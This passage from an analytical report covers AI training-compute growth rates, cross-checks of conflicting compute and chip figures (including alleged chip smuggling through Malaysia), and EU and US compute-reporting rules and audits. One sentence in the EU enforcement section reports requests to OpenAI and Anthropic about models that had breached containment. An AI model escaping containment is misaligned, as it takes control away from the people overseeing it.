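The result depends on whether the fit includes two DeepMind models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These Go-playing models used far more compute than other models of 2017, mostly to simulate games, and Epoch AI leaves them out as untypical. Including them lowers estimated growth after the break from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Earlier studies had the same problem. As Sevilla and colleagues describe, one analysis of 15 systems up to 2018 found that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Another, published in 2021,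 argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years before.

Small choices in the search for breakpoints also change the growth estimates. In its comparison of Chinese models with others, Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of a breakpoint. Lowering that to five would have produced a break in late 2019 for the non-Chinese models and cut their estimated growth from 4.8 to 4.4 times a year. For the Chinese models, simply choosing the fit with the lowest BIC would have raised estimated growth from 2.9 to 3.5 times a year. The estimated time they would need to reach the non-Chinese level of early 2025 would then have fallen from two years to a year and a half.

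For all notable models, the search found no break that clearly improved on a straight line. Looking for a break near the end of the data can make the estimate of recent growth very uncertain. When Epoch AI allowed a break, the upper end of the interval for recent growth was more than 100,000 times a year, because in some samples the last segment covered only a few months.

A slowdown may therefore take years to show up in data on models. If growth fell from 4.5x to 3x a year and five large models with known compute came out every year, then with the usual scatter it would take almost five years for the interval for the new rate to exclude the old one. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4x a year for notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x, which includes both much slower and much faster growth.

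### Testing a growth rate on later models

Checking a growth rate against models released later is a useful alternative to more statistics. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3×10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year would put the largest model at 1×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2×10²⁵ FLOP. The check partly reused data that had helped set the growth rate. Using only models from before GPT-3, an analyst would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for the top ten, which would have given a much wider forecast range.

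Grok 4 is a fairer test because xAI released it in July 2025, more than a year after the data ended. Extrapolating the same rates to that date gives 3.6×10²⁶ to 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶. Training compute grew by an average factor of 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

After that, the missing figures make the test impossible. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the public record doesn't show whether developers have since trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. If they have, growth may have continued at the old pace. If nobody had exceeded Grok 4 by November 2026, average growth since GPT-3 would be only 3.2 times a year.

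### Published growth rates

Analysts have published growth rates for several quantities that are easy to confuse. The latest figure for training compute is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which follows the five largest language models. The interval for the total stock of chips comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis.

| Quantity | Data period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
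|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 4–6 |
| Training compute, top ten models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 |
| Training compute, notable models | 2010 to 2025 | 4.4 times | Not given |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit speed | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Total stock of AI chips | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 2.7–4.1 |
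| Capacity of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5 times | Not given |
| Largest single data center | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times | Not given |

The trend in the first row may end in late 2025, even though Epoch AI updated the page in November 2026. The page says that compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at a growth rate of 5 times a year. An end date in late 2025 fits Costa's finding that the closed models of 2026 have no compute figures.

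### Why the rates differ

Training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance partly because training runs have become longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of company-owned systems grew about 3.0 times a year, measured in each system's fastest number format. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.2 times a year, which matches the growth in training compute for the top ten models since 2018.

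The lower rate for supercomputers, 2.5 times a year, is based only on 16-bit speed and includes systems owned by governments and universities, which grew more slowly, at 1.9 times a year. It comes from 1.6 times as many chips each year and 1.6 times the performance per chip.

Training time can't keep growing at this pace. Epoch AI sees economic reasons for developers to avoid runs longer than about nine months, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and supercomputers kept growing at the same rate as before, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2 to 3.0 times a year.

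The two rates for chips, 3.3 and 2.5 times a year, differ mainly in the periods they cover. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted its 3.3 figure to quarterly sales, although it describes the result as growth in total capacity. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was introducing the H100, and about 2.5 times a year afterward. One year at 6 and two years at 2.5 average out to 3.3 or 3.4 times a year.

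Some of the remaining difference arises because a stock and the additions to it can grow at different rates. When sales growth slows, the stock's growth slows later, because the stock still contains so few old chips. Suppose the stock at the end of 2022 equaled five quarters of sales at that date's pace, and sales then grew at the rates just given. The stock would grow 3.3-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. Applying the 3.3 figure to 2026 would overestimate that year's growth. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart mention some evidence that growth in sales has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

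Changes in what a database covers can look like growth. The January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table of chip sales covers Nvidia from early 2022 and Google from the end of 2022, but Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Adding up the rows gives about 534,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2023 and 925,000 for the next quarter, an increase of 73%. For Nvidia and Google alone, the increase is 30%.

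If the three later companies had held the same share of sales all along, fitting a line to these totals for 2022 to 2025 would give growth of about 3.3 times a year when the true rate was 3.0. The real effect of the gap is probably smaller, because more than half of the added capacity came from two new chips, AMD's MI300X and Amazon's Trainium2.

Incomplete coverage is a bigger worry for supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the share varies widely by company: 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud division and none for Apple. The dataset includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Google could have had several of the world's ten largest systems without appearing on the list.

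Undercounting a total by a constant fraction would not bias its estimated growth rate, but if coverage fell from 20% to 10% over six years, true growth of 2.8 times a year would look like 2.5. The published interval of 2.4 to 2.7 does not account for changes in coverage. It is narrow because the 57 systems in the regression lie close to a line, which is little evidence about the systems that are missing.

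Leading developers are also expanding faster than the industry as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. It cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that would mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier. A world total does not show this difference in growth because it combines the leaders with everyone else.

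Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips for some time, but not forever. Grok 4's training used about 0.05% of the compute that the 16 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could deliver in a year at full speed. If the compute of the largest run grew 5 times a year and the stock 2.5 times, that share would double every year and take more than seven years to reach 10%.

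## Finding reports that conflict with other evidence

A developer's power use, cloud bill and data centers all reflect the same fleet of chips, so an analyst who has information on two of them can use one to predict the other. If the prediction is far off, at least one figure is wrong or measures something other than the analyst thought. Misunderstood figures are far more common than wrong ones, so it makes sense to rule out a misunderstanding before suspecting that a company hid chips or made a false claim.

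### From a gap to an explanation

The prediction has to come from evidence that played no part in the reported figure. The analyst then compares the gap with the combined error, using the same formula as for ranking two developers:

z = ln(reported / predicted) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors on a logarithmic scale. If z is between −1.645 and 1.645, the gap is within the 90% range and needs no special explanation. For example, the power-based and spending-based estimates of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024 differ by 32%, but both intervals are wide, so z is only 0.8. Errors of this size would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

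A larger gap usually has one of five ordinary explanations. Earlier examples show how much each can matter:

| Explanation | Example | Gap it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Treating a whole facility's power as the power of its computing equipment | 1.1 to 1.7 times |
| Timing | Treating OpenAI's total spending for 2025 as its rate at year-end | 1.5 times |
| Rounding | A disclosed 0.2 GW that was really 0.15 GW | 1.3 times |
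| Price | Assuming $1.50 per H100e-hour instead of $2.00 | 1.3 times |
| Double counting | Counting Anthropic's rented chips under Google as well | Up to 1.2 times |

Two of these together can easily double a figure. An analyst who tries enough explanations will find one to fit any gap, so each explanation should also predict something else the analyst can check. For instance, if a company's power figure covers whole facilities, correcting for cooling should make the price the company pays per chip-hour look normal.

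### Anthropic's spending and its power

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. But OpenAI's leaked memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of the year, or 74% of OpenAI's own 1.9 GW. If a dollar had bought both companies the same amount of power, Anthropic would have had only about 0.8 GW.

The two percentages differ by a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI allows an error of 20% either way on Anthropic's spending. Applying the same allowance to OpenAI's spending, and using Epoch AI's intervals for the two power figures, gives a combined error of a factor of 1.6 and a z of 2.0. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20. Both power figures came from OpenAI, so some of their error probably cancels, which makes chance even less likely to explain the gap.

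Rounding explains little. It allows Anthropic's share of the power to be anywhere from 69% to 78%.

Timing is a more plausible explanation for the gap, because the spending figures cover a full year and the power figures describe its last day. If spending grew smoothly, Anthropic's annual rate at year-end was about $10.8 billion, or 44% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year. But for timing alone to explain the gap, Anthropic's annual rate would have had to reach about $18 billion by the end of December.

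Later figures make that unlikely. Anthropic's prospectus gives $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI cites a report that the company planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter. If both are right, Anthropic spent about $3 billion in the first quarter, an annual rate of $12 billion. The prospectus may define these expenses differently from the earlier reports, but the difference would have to be large for this explanation to hold.

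The two companies also use different chips. Much of Anthropic's fleet consists of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per MW, compared with 977 for Anthropic's mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs. Anthropic therefore had somewhat less computing capacity per megawatt than OpenAI. Converting both companies' power to H100e lowers Anthropic's share from 74% to 68%.

The memo may also have used a different definition of power for Anthropic. If 1.4 GW covered whole facilities, and these used 1.37 times as much power as their equipment (the middle of Epoch AI's range), the equipment drew only about 1.0 GW. The table applies these corrections one after another:

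| Correction | Share of OpenAI's spending | Share of OpenAI's capacity | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 74% | 1.8 times |
| Year-end spending rate | 44% | 74% | 1.7 times |
| Capacity in H100e | 44% | 68% | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's power covers whole facilities | 44% | 51% | 1.2 times |

Without the last correction, price would have to explain most of what remains, with Anthropic paying about $1.03 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.60. In surveys from August 2025, Nvidia rentals on long contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60. If Anthropic paid $1.30 for everything except Trainium2, it would have paid only about $0.70 for Trainium2. That is low, but Amazon designs the chip, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. With the last correction, Anthropic's average price would be about $1.39, which is in line with the surveys.

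Amazon's Project Rainier sites provide a check that doesn't rely on either company's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi had about 200,000 H100e, though it is less certain that Anthropic was the only user there. At 754 H100e per MW, the two sites together would draw about 0.89 GW, which is more than the 0.8 GW predicted from spending, even before adding the Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic also rented.

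The two sites are also some evidence against the facility definition. They would make up 87% of Anthropic's fleet if its equipment drew 1.0 GW, and 64% if it drew 1.4 GW. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2's share was between 35% and 70%, although it based that range largely on the size of Rainier. The 1.0 GW figure could still be right if other customers used much of the Mississippi site.

OpenAI probably didn't misstate the number deliberately. Its motive would have been to understate Anthropic's capacity, but the spending figures suggest that the number was too high.

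Epoch AI keeps the memo's figure despite the conflict. Multiplying its median of 1,377 MW by 865 H100e per MW for the whole fleet gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Cheaper chips probably explain most of the conflict, but the spending evidence is a reason to favor the lower half of that interval.

The conflict also affects estimates of Anthropic's compute growth. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it divided an estimated spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, which gives 209,000 H100e. An increase from 209,000 to 1.19 million is 5.7-fold growth in a year. Using spending for both dates, and assuming that the price fell to $1.30, would give 4.5-fold growth.

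### Balancing parts, chips and sites

Manufacturing offers another kind of check, because every chip uses up parts that other companies sell:

parts used = chips sold × parts per chip / yield + parts in unsold stock

Epoch AI tracks three of the inputs to AI chip production: the silicon wafers that processors are cut from, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If the estimated chip sales required more packaging than the world could supply, either the sales estimate would be too high or the supply estimate too low. If much of the packaging seemed to go unused, the sales estimate might be missing some chips. Wafers are less useful for finding missing chips because makers of phone processors and other products buy them too.

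TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometer process was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI divided this by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers, while SemiAnalysis had estimated 385,000. Epoch AI's figures were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters of that year, which suggests that the differences share a cause. Epoch AI suspects the cause is its use of a fixed price. An average price of $20,800 to $22,700 per wafer, depending on the quarter, would remove the difference.

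Epoch AI estimates total revenue from high-bandwidth memory differently because manufacturers don't consistently report it separately. It divides one manufacturer's revenue from this memory by that manufacturer's estimated share of the market. The quarterly figures add up to about $35 billion for 2025, which matches an estimate from the manufacturer Micron and is close to Goldman Sachs's $36 billion. The individual quarters are less reliable because they depend on another firm's estimates of market share.

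Timing can easily create a false gap in these balances. Packaging takes place about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's chips to the previous quarter. If sales are growing 2.5-fold a year and an analyst instead compares packaging with chips sold in the same quarter, manufacturers will appear to have used 17% more packaging than those chips required.

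A balance of chips produced and delivered also has to include unsold stock. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including unfinished chips. Reuters reported that Nvidia held roughly 700,000 H200 chips at the end of 2025, which it probably intended for China. Omitting them would have left roughly 700,000 H100e unaccounted for between the factory and the customer. Nvidia records inventory at production cost, so dividing that figure by a selling price gives too few chips.

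Comparing the number of chips sold with the number located works poorly globally, because the supercomputer data that the Federal Reserve (2026) and others use cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of capacity.

The comparison is more useful for a single company with an inventory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China or could have been waiting for installation. If Megaspeed's imports had grown 2.5-fold a year and installation took two quarters, the slow end of the usual range, it would have had about 86,000 chips installed. Megaspeed's actual growth could have been quite different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that an ordinary installation delay can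 produce a gap this large. Epoch AI's own model also allows for none of the chips having been diverted.

### Servers missing from Malaysia's records

Trade records allow a similar comparison, because one country's exports should appear among another's imports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz that compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade in servers. Chinese customs counted $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, while Malaysian customs counted only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but says it "does not prove diversion."

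Part of the evidence is that China recorded the servers at prices of $80,000 to $150,000 each, which Epoch AI considers typical of AI servers. Concluding that they were smuggled also requires assuming that the chips inside were banned and that someone concealed the exports.

Shipping delays can explain very little of the gap. Imports averaged about $250 million a month, so even if a whole month's shipments arrived in a different period, about $3 billion of the gap would remain. Freight and insurance, which import values often include and export values often leave out, are also small compared with the price of these goods.

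Differences in definition could matter more. Customs offices often classify imports by country of origin and exports by their next destination. If a factory in Malaysia sold servers to a dealer in Singapore, who resold them to a buyer in China, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. Malaysia's export figures might also leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone. Neither discrepancy would require a false declaration, although smugglers could use the same routes.

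The prices fit more than one kind of chip. At the average prices used earlier for Nvidia's chips, eight H20s cost about $98,000 and eight H100s about $226,000, not counting the rest of the server. Nvidia could sell H20s to China without a special license until April 2025. The recorded prices therefore fit a legal H20 server better than a full H100 server, unless the importers declared too low a value or the servers held fewer chips. But there is little reason to hide a legal export, so H20s would not explain the gap.

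The amount of computing capacity unaccounted for also depends on the type of chip. If the missing $3.2 billion paid for H20 servers, it bought roughly 30,000 H100e. With the mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips that Epoch AI assumes for one large American smuggling case, it would have bought about 180,000.

Direct evidence shows that smugglers use this route, but not on what scale. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million) in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officers found another 30 falsely described servers in October. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, identified 50 shipments of Nvidia chips, worth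 $13.4 million, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Their value is less than 0.5% of the gap in the trade data. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that some of the high-value records C4ADS examined gave no weight or freight cost and had suspiciously round values.

Large imports into Malaysia are weaker evidence of the alleged trade. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. That was enough hardware to supply the alleged trade, but companies were also building data centers in Malaysia, which could explain the imports.

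The responses from those involved address smuggling in general or other cases. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched," according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Malaysia investigated a Chinese company's use of Nvidia servers in 2025 and found no illicit trade, but it has since become more open to the possibility. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister offered to cooperate with American controls and asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had just used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte said it had obtained the required permits and a promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations.

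### Both ends of the smuggling trade

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user there, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points. Public allegations of diverted or missing chips add up to about 282,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI adjusted these for false or exaggerated claims and assumed that the public record covers 10% to 80% of all diversion, which gives a median of 530,000 H100e. It also estimated sales in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the volume each might sell, which gives about 700,000 H100e.

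The close agreement between the medians provides little support for the combined estimate of 660,000. The intervals run from 180,000 to 1.6 million and from 230,000 to 2.3 million, so the estimates could have differed almost fivefold without conflicting. They also share some sources.

The allegations need the same checks. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion scheme, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers as reaching China. The $2.5 billion covers everything sent to an intermediary. A Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

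Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes another allegation, that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, worth at least $7.5 billion to China. Reuters could not verify the allegation. The implied price of about $31,000 per chip is reasonable for those models. But the count is well above the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported, and Epoch AI thinks the company's missing chips were mostly Blackwells. Unless one of the reports is wrong, they must describe largely different chips.

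### Models far from the trend

A fitted trend can also supply the prediction, but it is a weak test of a single model. Given the usual scatter among the largest models, a model must be about 14 times above or below the trend line to fall outside the 90% range. For notable models of all sizes, the factor is about 900. A developer that understated its training compute tenfold would pass either test. Even if every figure were correct, about four models in a sample of 40 would fall outside the range by chance.

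Comparing a model's reported compute with its test scores is a more sensitive check, but better methods can make reported compute look too low, just as underreporting does. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same score. For a model two years newer than the comparison models, the reported compute will then be a ninth of what the comparison predicts, even if the developer reported it correctly.

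DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth as much training compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, yet matched or beat it on many benchmarks. It needed less compute because its design activates only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Anyone can confirm the parameter counts from the published models. The token counts come from the developers, but DeepSeek's is consistent with its figures for chip-hours and speed.

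Checking for this kind of consistency is the best available way to tell efficiency from misreporting. When a developer publishes only a total, an analyst can't make this comparison, and a surprising figure could reflect either one. A model can also fall below the trend because its developer changed priorities, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

These tests check only the amount of compute, so they would not detect a developer that reported the right number of operations but lied about which chips performed them.

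### Small gaps and false alarms

Suppose two analysts each estimate the world's stock at 10 million H100e, using independent evidence, and each has a 90% chance of being within 15%. The error in the difference between their estimates is:

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 million H100e

The analysts therefore can't distinguish a gap smaller than about 2 million from ordinary error. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was smaller than that. The analysts would detect a real gap of 2.1 million only about half the time, and the gap would have to be about 3.2 million for an 80% chance of detection. To detect a gap of 500,000, they would need to know each total to within about 3.5%.

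An error that both analysts share, such as the same wrong chip price, would leave no gap to find.

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when wrong reports are rare. Suppose 1 report in 50 is wrong, and a test catches 80% of wrong reports but also flags 5% of sound ones. For 1,000 reports, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports | 16 | 4 | 20 |
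| Sound reports | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All reports | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

About a quarter of the flags (16 of 65) are correct. This share depends heavily on how common wrong reports are, which nobody knows for AI compute. If 1 in 10 reports were wrong, 64% of the flags would be correct.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more wrong reports. If the test flagged only 1% of sound reports and 60% of wrong ones, just over half of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 8 of the 20 wrong reports.

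Applying a second test to the 65 flagged reports works better. If it is just as accurate and its errors are independent, it will flag about 13 of the 16 wrong reports and 2 or 3 of the 49 sound ones, so about 84% of the reports flagged by both tests will be wrong. The second test has to use different evidence. If the first test flagged a sound report because the analyst mistook facility power for equipment power, another test based on the same power figure will probably flag it again.

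## What legal reporting and per-project audits add

Checks against outside evidence can show that a compute figure is doubtful, but they rarely supply the right one. A regulator can require the developer to state its training compute and explain how it got the number. An auditor can then compare that number with the records of the training run.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to report training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", so its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

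The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the counting rules. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer has to estimate a model's compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking the total, because later training could push the model over the threshold. In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how it was estimated.

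Developers may estimate compute by any method, including the two standard ones, which are counting operations and calculating from the chips used and how long they ran. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's "best judgement", but the guidelines do not specify how confident the developer must be. Operations count equally whether they are performed in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

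A second threshold helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission generally assumes it is if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on the assumed chip utilization. In one example, the Commission assumes 50% utilization and estimates that an image model trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips took 1.08×10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. At 40%, the estimate would be 8.6×10²² FLOP, which is under it.

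Outsiders have even more trouble near this threshold. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. More than a third of the candidates could have been on either side of the threshold.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

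### Who sees the figures

The notification goes to the Commission, not the public. Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers computing resources and energy use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must give it to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, when it asks. National authorities can request information through the AI Office. The only summary developers must publish covers the content they used for training.

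The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list need not include compute figures. If a model is listed because it crossed the compute threshold, an analyst would learn only that its total training compute was above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Compute does not seem to have been an early priority for enforcement. In late 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about models that had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

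### American thresholds

The United States had a federal reporting scheme before the EU's rules took effect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. The order also covered large computing clusters, regardless of their use. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

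California and New York both have laws covering developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and a report on each new model, but not the model's compute. A developer might therefore calculate a total to find out whether the law applies and never disclose it.

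### What goes into the total

Under the EU guidelines, a developer's compute estimate includes all training that changes the model's parameters, as well as the training of any earlier model whose parameters the developer reused. It also includes generating synthetic data, unless that data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

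The guidelines exclude compute used only to test the model or only to help the developer's staff learn something. An abandoned training run probably belongs in the second group, although the guidelines do not mention that case. They also exclude compute used to train the larger "teacher" model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on the teacher's outputs.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pretraining, that fine-tuning adds little compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often to keep recalculating. Casper and colleagues would count nearly all the compute the developer used on the way to the final model. They would exclude compute for work that only reduces risks to society, and compute used to produce resources that anyone can get for free.

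Suppose that a developer releases a model after the work in this table, with compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Work | Compute | Heim and Koessler | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data | 1.5 | No | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.0 | No | Counted | Counted |
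| An abandoned training run | 2.5 | No | Probably not | Counted |
| Training the teacher model | 20.0 | No | No | Counted |
| Total | | 5.5 | 8.0 | 30.5 |

The first two methods put the model under the EU threshold, and the last puts it three times over. The choice of what to count changes the total by a factor of 5.5, far more than the 30% error the EU allows.

Heim and Koessler's second reason has weakened since 2024. They put fine-tuning at about 1% of pretraining compute in most cases and 14% in the highest language-model case they knew of. Developers of reasoning models have since scaled up reinforcement learning so much that counting only pretraining could miss a large part of the total. Their third reason still holds for the many companies that make small changes to someone else's model.

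Under a separate EU rule, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used roughly 1.5×10²³ FLOP, and a third of the training compute of Meta's original model is about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, so even a very rough estimate shows that this step alone was far below the limit.

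If another company had built DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3, it would have come closer to the limit, which is a third of V3's compute, or 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP. The early, very uncertain estimate for R1's reinforcement learning was 6×10²³ FLOP. If the true figure was more than about 1.8 times that, the company would have been over the limit.

### Documented estimates and the risk of gaming

Casper and colleagues accept that developers often cannot count compute exactly. A developer that buys text from another company's closed model, for example, doesn't know how many operations that model performed. They propose that developers make reasonable estimates and document them, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no market price.

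A developer near a threshold could choose whichever assumptions kept its estimate below it, and small understatements could be enough. If a model really took 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, understating both the chip-hours and the utilization by 10% would give 9.7×10²⁴, which is under the EU threshold but still close enough that the true figure is within 30% of the estimate. Doing this knowingly would break the rules, since the estimate has to be the developer's best judgment, but a regulator who saw only the total could not tell.

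Casper and colleagues reply that developers should have to file an itemized report that an auditor can check. For each activity, the report would give the purpose, the calculation, the evidence for any estimate, and the reason for any omission. They also suggest a separate threshold based on cost. A developer might be able to dispute how much compute it bought from an outside company, but it would have an invoice showing the price.

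An itemized report makes this kind of gaming riskier because the developer must record the utilization it assumed, which an auditor could compare with the measured value. This only works if someone occasionally checks. The EU notification is supposed to include a description of the method, and the guidelines call for developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so the EU already has part of what Casper and colleagues want.

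Better documentation does not help when the rules permit the omission. In the example, a developer could publish its synthetic data before training on it, which would lower the EU total from 8.0×10²⁴ to 6.5×10²⁴ FLOP. Casper and colleagues would close this loophole by counting anything the developer had released recently, perhaps within the previous six months.

Distillation is a larger loophole. A developer could train a teacher with 2×10²⁵ FLOP, keep it for internal research and release only a smaller model distilled from it. The released model would stay under the threshold, and the developer might never have to report the teacher. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million cost excludes the training of the R1 model that DeepSeek used to improve it. That omission may not have been very large, because R1's reinforcement learning seems to have taken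 far less compute than training V3.

If a developer uses one teacher to train ten small models, counting the teacher's compute toward each would put all ten over the threshold. That may suit a regulator who worries about capable models that appear to have used little compute, but adding up the ten totals would count the teacher's compute ten times.

### What an audit examines

A per-project audit calculates the total compute used for one model from records of the work. The auditor would start with the log of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks. The log lists how many chips each job used and for how long, which gives the job's chip-hours. The auditor can then compare the sum for all jobs with the cloud bill, or with the data center's own hardware records, to check whether any jobs are missing from the log.

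The auditor then has to work out which jobs contributed to the model. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and later runs usually start from one of them. The auditor can follow these checkpoints from the released model back to the first run. The developer's records should also show which runs it abandoned and which generated training data.

Finally, the auditor calculates the operations for each job by both standard methods, once from the code and token log and once from the chip-hours and measured utilization. The two results should roughly agree. Outside analysts could do something similar for DeepSeek-V3, but only with figures DeepSeek chose to publish.

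Measuring utilization separately for each job matters because utilization varies so much between kinds of work. Here are plausible records for the example, assuming that the developer used H100 chips and measured utilization against their 16-bit speed:

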